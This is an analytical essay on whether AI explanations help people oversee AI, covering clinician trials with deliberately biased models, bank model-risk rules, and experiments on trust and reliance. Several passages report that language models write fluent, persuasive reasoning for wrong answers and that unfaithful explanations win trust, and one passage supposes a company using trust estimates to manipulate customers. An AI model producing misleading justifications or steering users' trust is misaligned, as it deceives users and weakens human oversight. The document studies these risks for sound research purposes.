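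The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI. They then saw AI predictions for six more, three from a normal model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One bias made the model predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw each prediction explained by a heat map, which highlights the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction most. For the biased predictions, the heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians.

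Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0 percent of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal predictions | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Normal predictions with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model did far more harm than the normal one did good, and heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Even that recovery could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Heat maps may therefore help somewhat, but the study makes it unlikely that they could have prevented nearly all of the harm.

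The result is worse for the independent-review condition than it first appears, because these heat maps gave clinicians a real clue that something was wrong. If clinicians miss a fault despite such a clue, they are unlikely to catch one when the software gives a reason that looks right, as the antibiotic software does. About two-thirds of participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might help. The study tested only one kind of explanation, on written cases in an online survey, and a heat map is a poor way to show that a model is using a patient's age.

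Later experiments qualify the result. In one, Prinster and colleagues (2024) asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. One group saw the relevant area of the image marked, and the other saw information about how the AI generally reached its decisions. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time with marked images and 85.3 percent with general information. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, so marking the image did not protect physicians against bad advice.

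More specialised explanations may do better. Chanda and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose images of moles and melanomas. The dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI system that explained its diagnoses using the features dermatologists look for than with one that gave no explanation. The study did not include deliberately biased models, so it suggests only that explanations can help experts use a good system.

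Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and all could consult recommendations from a large language model. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. The trial was small and had no group that received the model's answers without its reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning made things worse. It suggests that readable advice and a course on AI are not enough to make doctors catch a model's errors.

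### Proof of performance, readable models or explanations for auditors

If professionals can't reliably use explanations to catch errors, a regulator could stop asking for them and instead require developers to show that a system is accurate in a specified use. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and later trials showed that it worked. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting them to save lives, until a trial found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

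Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by looking at the explanations themselves. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. A highlighted patch of lung might contain signs of pneumonia or an artifact from the X-ray machine, and doctors tend to assume that the model relied on the feature they would have used.

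However, a system that performs well in one hospital may perform worse in another. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on more than 27,000 patients at a US hospital. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and it ranked patients by risk much less accurately than its developer had reported. Supporters of performance testing can reply that a test, not an explanation, exposed this failure. Their position therefore depends on independent tests wherever doctors use the system, repeated as patients and practices change.

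The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models simple enough to read. She objected to post-hoc explanations because a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that such an explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is convincing against a simple summary of everything a complex model does. It is weaker against an explanation of one case, since "a lower debt would have reversed this decision" can be exactly true without describing the rest of the model.

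The best case for readable models comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the same hospital records to predict which patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma reduced the risk of death, and the network had probably learned this too. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A model that classed these patients as low-risk might have led doctors to send them home.

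Both models would have scored better in a test on past records because of this dangerous rule. A clinical trial might have exposed it, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk. With a readable model, doctors can spot the rule and remove it before anyone is harmed. But they have to know enough medicine to recognise that it is wrong, and they may not notice a less surprising mistake.

### What simple models cost in accuracy

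Critics of Rudin's position worry that readable models are less accurate, which in medicine could mean more missed diagnoses. Caruana and colleagues provided one test in 2015, when they returned to the pneumonia records with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age or blood pressure, and a few terms for pairs of inputs. About 86 percent of the time, it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. That was roughly as good as the original neural network and slightly better than a random forest, a more complex method that combines many decision trees. The asthma rule was visible as one of the readable model's terms.

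Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression, a standard and fairly readable method, with machine learning for clinical predictions. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage on average. It did better in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, so part of its reputation may come from unfair tests. However, some of the machine-learning methods, such as single decision trees, were also readable, and a complex model could still be much better in individual cases.

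These results concern data in tables, where each column has a meaning. A pixel in an X-ray or a word in a doctor's notes means little by itself, and the most accurate models for images and text are large neural networks. Rudin's group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on some tasks. But the viewer still has to guess which shared feature made the model rate two patches as similar, and Ghassemi and colleagues found a similar problem with heat maps. A regulator could reasonably ask developers who use tabular data to justify an opaque model by showing how much accuracy it gains, but the same demand would exclude many of the best systems for images and text.

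A third option is to keep using opaque models but give explanations to developers and auditors instead of doctors. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) used this approach on models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They found the models relied partly on irrelevant features, such as text markers at the edge of the image, which differed between the hospitals that supplied the images. Engineers can spend weeks investigating such clues, which doctors can't do in the minutes they have to treat a patient.

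Auditors can also miss faults. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that common post-hoc methods often failed to reveal an irrelevant pattern that the user did not already suspect, especially one that is hard to see, such as blur. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, findings from mechanistic interpretability remain underused in medical AI because the people who would depend on them cannot certify them as valid.

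Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, combine the three options. They want experts to certify systems by testing predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and they favour readable models where possible. They would keep explanation tools for tasks such as debugging, but would not present them to users as a reason for trust. They also cite a study in which Hoffman classified 34 systems that generate explanations. Most gave shallow explanations, and few let users interact in the ways that help them most, such as exploring how a system behaves in different cases.

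This division of work fits the evidence better than any of the three positions alone. Each method catches faults that another can miss. Independent testing exposed the sepsis system's faults, and a readable model exposed the asthma rule. But certification would have to continue after release, because a system that passes once can still fail later or in another setting. Banks have long checked models this way.

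### How banks check their models

Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the other documents withdrawn at the same time, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

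The central idea in both versions is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Under the 2026 text, these reviewers need the expertise to find problems, enough independence to remain objective and enough influence within the bank to have the problems fixed.

Validators examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. Suppose a model predicts that 60 of 2,000 borrowers will default, and 90 do. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by about 8 either way, so something is probably wrong. The validator might find that nearly all the extra defaults came from self-employed borrowers. The bank could then stop using the model for them while it looks for the cause.

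This restriction protects the bank even if nobody understands the model. The Federal Reserve mentions similar limits for cases where a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete. It also warns that a sound model becomes risky when a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. Medical regulators rely on the same idea when they approve a device for a particular group of patients.

Interpretability has a modest role in the 2026 guidance. Validators assessing a model's design may be able to examine the theory behind it, as with a formula for pricing bonds. Where this isn't practical, the agencies suggest other checks, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank can therefore choose a different check, and the agencies don't say how faithful or stable an interpretability measure has to be.

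The 2026 guidance is looser than its predecessor in several ways. The 2011 text called for documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. The new guidance says only that "adequate documentation" helps a bank manage model risk, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. Supervisors will not criticise banks solely for ignoring the guidance, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

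### Generative AI in banks

The 2026 guidance covers ordinary statistical models and AI, except for generative and agentic AI, which the agencies left out because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to rely on their own risk management for those systems. The guidance's one reference to interpretability measures therefore does not apply to large language models, which mechanistic interpretability researchers study most. In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to request public comments soon on banks' use of AI.

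PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that questions about AI had already become part of routine bank examinations. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published an AI guide for examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the guide's questions, documents and risk levels.

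On 4 November, the OCC partly filled the gap at the federal level. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order introduced the term. The OCC wants examiners to look mainly at what would happen if a system failed and how much it can do without a person. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

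Under the OCC's framework, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when it classifies a system's risk, along with how reversible the system's decisions are and how sensitive its data are. Principles from the model-risk guidance "may be instructive", but the framework creates no enforceable requirements. An examiner can ask how a bank tests and monitors a chatbot, but no federal model-risk rule requires the bank to explain how the model works internally.

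Some banks are studying mechanistic interpretability anyway. In 2024, Golgoon and colleagues at the card company Discover examined how GPT-2 small processed a prompt about possible violations of fair-lending law. In an October 2026 podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discussed their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Neither example shows that a bank relies on such methods for systems its customers or staff use.

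Limited access to models may prevent many banks from going further. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may not give banks the code, data or methods behind a model, but still considers it sound practice to understand the model's design and performance. A bank that can only query a developer's chatbot would need the developer's cooperation to use mechanistic interpretability on it, or would have to switch to a model whose weights are public.

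## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance: what experiments with explanations show

Unlike a bank's validators, most people who use AI see an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and decide within minutes whether to accept it. The argument's fourth premise is that explanations lead these people to rely on AI more wisely.

The premise is about what people do, but many studies measure how they feel. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help you when you can't be certain it will. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's advice. Trustworthiness is a fact about the system, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

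Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each exist without the other two. A loan officer may trust a poor model but never use it, because the bank hasn't bought it. An officer at another bank may think the same model is useless but follow it, because the bank penalises staff who override it. A third bank may own an excellent model that its officers neither trust nor use.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that earlier reviews warn against concluding, as a researcher who watched only the second officer might, that a model has earned its user's trust. Records of chatbot conversations have a similar limitation, since they show what users typed next but rarely what they believed or later did.

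### A weak link between explanations and trust

The broadest evidence on trust comes from a meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis (2025), *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, which pooled the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. It found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (Parts of the paper give 0.194.) A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

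The narrow interval describes the average across studies, whose results varied widely. About 78 percent of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4. A regulator therefore can't use the average to predict how explanations would affect trust in a particular system.

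Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. The pooled figure doesn't account for how good the systems were, so it can't show whether the added trust was warranted. Suppose one lender's model is right 95 percent of the time and another's 60 percent, and explanations raise officers' trust in both by one point on a five-point scale. Both results would add to a positive correlation, even though the officers now trust the second model more than its accuracy warrants.

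Atf and Lewis advise designers to work on a system's trustworthiness instead of trying to influence how people feel about it. Those feelings may have little to do with explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool for calculating their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated its detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers rather than a company had made it.

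Explanations can also reduce trust. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a detailed explanation may alert people to a system's limitations. Whether this counts as a failure or a success depends on whether the aim is to increase trust or to help people decide when to withhold it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on AI wisely, researchers usually ask them to decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures that other researchers introduced in 2023 and that have since become common:

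- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm.

Cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because they don't show whether the person could tell good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance requires high scores for both switching and holding firm. Somebody who always follows the AI scores 100 percent for switching and 0 for holding firm, and somebody who always ignores it scores the reverse.

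In an invented example, loan officers and a model disagree about 60 applications. Without explanations, the officers switch in 50 percent of the cases where the model is right and hold firm in 70 percent of those where it is wrong. Explanations make the model more persuasive, so the officers now switch in 75 percent of the cases where they should and hold firm in only 30 percent. The number of correct decisions depends on how often the model is right:

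| Cases of disagreement | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right in 40, wrong in 20 | 20 + 14 = 34 | 30 + 6 = 36 |
| Model right in 20, wrong in 40 | 10 + 28 = 38 | 15 + 12 = 27 |

The officers respond to explanations in the same way in both rows. On average, explanations increase the number of correct decisions by 0.25 for each disagreement in which the model is right and reduce it by 0.4 for each one in which the model is wrong. Explanations therefore help only if the model is right more than 1.6 times as often as it is wrong in these disagreements.

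A vendor who tested the explanations on the first set of applications could truthfully report that they improved decisions. But the officers would also have got 40 right by always following the model's advice. To expose this, a regulator could require vendors to include many cases where the model's advice is wrong in their tests and to report both measures.

One weakness of these measures is that they grade every decision by how it turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes this from grading a person's strategy. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time and follows an AI that is right 90 percent of the time will accept some wrong answers, but following the AI is sensible if they can't tell which answers are wrong. A low score for holding firm is more worrying when people had the knowledge to catch the mistake and didn't use it.

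### When people and AI are equally good

Early studies often reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with AI assistance 74.6 percent and the AI alone 87.0 percent. People would have done best by always following the AI's advice, as in the first row of the invented example.

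Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right 84 percent of the time on the reviews and 65 percent on the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation for a review highlighted the words that supported the answer, and the explanation for a logic question was a short written argument.

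People did better when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, people who saw both were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people alone and 84 percent for the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88 percent of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve results on any of the tasks, even when a person had chosen the highlighted words.

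On the beer reviews and logic questions, the averages hid two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they may have become wary of the AI.

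No AI method at the time could write reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones. This part of the experiment tested how people respond to a competent argument for a false conclusion. The setup seemed artificial in 2020, but current language models can write such arguments on request.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

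Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that explanations often failed because people didn't check them, since checking an argument about a text takes about as much effort as answering the question yourself. If that is right, explanations should work when a task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

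In one study, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, seeing the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Tracing the path is far quicker than solving a maze of that size, but it saves little work in a small one.

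The researchers then kept the path the same and changed how hard it was to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation. But when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong exits. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero. Still, the result suggests people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong.

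Participants also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong exits when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent. Since the AI was wrong one time in five, catching every mistake would have earned them at most an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate, and 0.2 cents at the lower. Accepting bad advice is therefore partly a choice about effort, which designers and employers can influence.

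The maze experiment is an unusually favourable case because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. Explanations from real systems may look equally good whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Explanations in conversation

Letting people ask questions might help when a single explanation doesn't give them what they need. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. The participants first decided alone, then could change their minds after seeing the prediction of an AI that was right 70 percent of the time.

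One group saw only the prediction. A second had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP and a method that finds the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. Two more groups got the same methods through a scripted chat, and one version of the chat prompted users to compare the explanations with their own reasons. The last group could ask questions in their own words to a language model, which ran the methods and described the results.

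| Explanations available | Switched when the AI was right | Held firm when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with prompts | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chat with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every group with explanations held firm significantly less often than the group without. The increase in correct switching was statistically significant only for the plain scripted chat. None of the differences in final accuracy was significant, and the AI alone would have been more accurate than every group.

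The language model was the most flexible of these tools and had the worst effect. People who used it almost always abandoned a correct decision when the AI disagreed. They were also worse than the other groups that received explanations at identifying which inputs mattered most to the AI, even though they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study. People who received no explanations spent an average of 22 minutes.

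He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. The results fit this idea, but the experiment did not test it directly. The participants also weren't loan officers, who might have been harder to persuade. Still, banks could plausibly offer tools like these to their staff, and a bank that judged the tools by how much time people spent with them would have chosen the language model.

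### Reasoning written by language models

Many people now see explanations they didn't ask for, because chatbots display their reasoning or a summary of it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) examined how this affects people who know something the AI doesn't. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model.

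In the first 20 decisions, the participants and the AI saw the same ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also saw a personality rating, as if they had interviewed the candidate. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating, which counted more than either of the others towards the correct answer. Participants always made their own decision before they saw the AI's advice.

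With the extra rating, people agreed with the AI in 77.3 percent of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7 percent when they saw a longer version. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 points for those who saw the longer version. These differences are small but statistically significant.

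The result matters for laws that rely on human oversight. A recruiter who has met a candidate can correct a screening system by using knowledge that is not in its data. In this experiment, showing people a system's reasoning made them use such knowledge less, even though they knew exactly what the system was missing.

Some people have neither extra information nor the skill to check an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, created this situation by giving high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw the language model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was right. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw different explanations.

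| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw an argument for an answer were more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The researchers conclude that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

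The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears. People who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgements as those who saw both sides. Among people who got no explanation, 47 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 41 to 44 percent in the other groups. With only about 200 judgements per group, a gap of six or seven points could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger test.

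The evidence is better for giving people something to check the answer against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people less likely to accept a language model's wrong answers and more likely to accept its right ones. In the same research, explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but helped less when the answer was right.

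Sources help people judge an answer only if they are relevant and people read them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which sources increased trust even when they gave the answer little support. A regulator who required chatbots to cite sources would also have to require that the sources support the chatbot's claims. Otherwise, the sources could mislead people in the same way a fluent argument can.

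Not every experiment finds that explanations mislead people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which people checked facts with an AI's help and could also see the evidence. They accepted no more wrong answers with explanations than without them, and they often used the evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Participants who said they relied more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less made more use of the evidence.

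Simple warnings are a weaker remedy for over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model generated with low confidence, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to keep accepting good advice. Some participants became more confident after a bad decision.

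### Explanations timed to the user's trust

A supporting explanation makes people more willing to accept advice, so it might help those who are too sceptical and harm those who are too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

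Trust strongly predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis. When doctors had first chosen a different diagnosis, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower. In the same cases, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

The researchers then showed some participants a supporting explanation, but only when their trust was below 5. They showed others reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when their trust was above 8.

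| When people saw the explanation | Change in wrong acceptances and rejections combined | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting reasons at low trust | 9% to 38% lower | 10% to 19% higher |
| Reasons for doubt at high trust | 19% to 36% lower | 8% to 20% higher |

The ranges cover three versions of the experiment and include only moments when trust was low or high. Showing the same explanations all the time was less effective and sometimes harmful. Constantly showing doctors supporting explanations, for example, lowered their accuracy. These results may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed, since averaging over sceptical and trusting users could hide benefits for one group and harm to the other.

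People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the delay may account for some of the benefit. When trust was high, making people wait 10 seconds without any explanation also reduced over-reliance. A fake "thinking" message shown before the AI's advice did not help.

The method depends on knowing how much people trust the system. Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict this well from behaviour alone, and few people would rate their trust after every question to a chatbot. Most users also don't find out immediately whether an answer was right. A company that could estimate trust might use the estimates to persuade customers, by reassuring sceptical ones and never giving trusting ones a reason to doubt.

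### What has to be easy to check

Explanations helped most in these experiments when people could use them to catch a wrong answer. Fok argues more generally that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's prediction, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

The rule explains the difference between the mazes and the loans. A path shows whether an exit is right, but a SHAP chart shows only which inputs moved the prediction, not whether the applicant will repay. The chart may still help a refused applicant, who isn't trying to predict repayment, find a mistake in the lender's data.

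Checking must also take much less effort than solving the problem, or people will either do the task themselves or accept the answer unchecked. Wrong answers must have a fault that people can recognise, such as a path through a wall or a source that contradicts the claim. People also need a reason to check, and an incentive of 1 cent per maze was not enough.

Employers can make people engage with an explanation, but this has drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which interfaces that forced people to think made them less likely to accept advice, whether it was wrong or right. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A regulator who judged explanations by satisfaction or trust might therefore reject the ones that worked.

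Raees and Papangelis found a similar pattern when they reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Forcing people to think and offering a second opinion helped, while explanations that showed important inputs or similar examples had no clear effect. But 20 of the studies used lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. These participants risked a few cents, so the results may not apply to a loan officer who is held responsible for bad loans.

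Findings from interpretability research fit these conditions poorly when the audience is an ordinary user. A highlighted path proves that an exit is right even if the AI guessed the exit and drew the path afterwards. The path would then be an unfaithful account of what produced the answer, but the user could still rely on the path. A perfectly faithful account of the circuit that chose the exit would leave most users no better able to tell whether the answer was right.

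An auditor's check, unlike a user's, can serve many people. If a million people use a system, a month of an auditor's work comes to about half a second per user, far less time than any of them would need to study an explanation. The auditor can find out how often the system is wrong and in what kinds of cases. A user who learns this can better decide when to be careful, but still has to judge whether a particular answer is wrong.

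## When an explanation is only a signal

Few users can check an explanation, but many will still judge a developer by whether it offers one. Similarly, diners may trust a restaurant more because it has an open kitchen, even if they never look in. Their reasoning is sound only if dirty restaurants are less likely to have open kitchens. Likewise, offering an explanation is evidence of a developer's trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy developer would find it harder to offer one.

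### What makes a signal informative

In economics, a signal is something people can choose to show and that others use to judge what they can't see. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used the term for features that job applicants can change, such as their education. An employer can see an applicant's degree but not how productive the applicant will be.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't affect their output. A unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would keep without it. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so only the more productive workers get it, and the employer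 can tell the two groups apart. If education cost everyone 0.5 a unit, all the workers would get it and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

A signal therefore has to be harder or riskier for a worse sender to send. A 300-page report on a model may take a developer months to write, but it reveals nothing about the developer's honesty if a dishonest one could write it with the same effort. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) gives the example of gazelles, which sometimes leap high into the air in front of a predator even though this wastes energy. One hypothesis is that leaping shows the predator they could outrun it, since a slow gazelle would take a much bigger risk by leaping.

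Language models have made explanations a weaker signal by making them easy to produce. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) cites research on three qualities that make a signal seem demanding to send: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and the sender gives something up to send it. A handwritten apology has more of these qualities than a text message. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer may have none of them, since the model can explain a wrong answer just as fluently. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw only one explanation trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

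Reputation could make up for some of this. Spence's model is about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas AI developers publish reports several times a year. If a developer's explanation turned out to be false, people might not believe its next one. But this deters a dishonest developer only if somebody can discover that the explanation was false.

### How far an explanation should change a belief

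Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In an invented example, someone is 80 percent sure that a developer is trustworthy. They know that 95 percent of trustworthy developers publish explanations of their models, and so do 90 percent of untrustworthy ones. If this developer publishes explanations, the chance that it is trustworthy becomes:

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 81%

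Suppose there is also an outside test, which 90 percent of trustworthy developers and 20 percent of untrustworthy ones pass. The table applies the same calculation to 100 developers, 80 of whom are trustworthy.

| What the developer does | Trustworthy developers | Untrustworthy developers | Chance that it is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes explanations | 76 | 18 | 81% |
| Publishes none | 4 | 2 | 67% |
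| Passes the test | 72 | 4 | 95% |
| Fails the test | 8 | 16 | 33% |

Passing the test is much better evidence that a developer is trustworthy than publishing an explanation is, because most untrustworthy developers fail the test but nearly all of them can publish an explanation. This is true even though trustworthy developers are slightly more likely to publish an explanation than to pass the test.

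Publishing more explanations would help very little. Even if each one were independent evidence, a developer would need about 28 of them to increase belief as much as passing the test once would. They wouldn't be independent, because a developer willing to publish one misleading explanation would probably publish others.

Nobody knows the real percentages for AI developers. But a regulator can often roughly judge the most important one, which is the percentage of untrustworthy developers who could produce the same evidence. Most of them could probably produce a well-written account of how a model works.

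### Explanations without content

People don't necessarily respond to explanations as Bayes' rule recommends. The best-known evidence is in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first, giving some no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

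| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but for large favours it worked no better than giving no reason. Popular accounts of the experiment often leave out the second result.

The evidence is also weak. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, and one of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to show. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the figures in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). Across both sizes of favour, 50 percent of people agreed when given an empty reason and 37.5 percent when given none. The difference of 12.5 points has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

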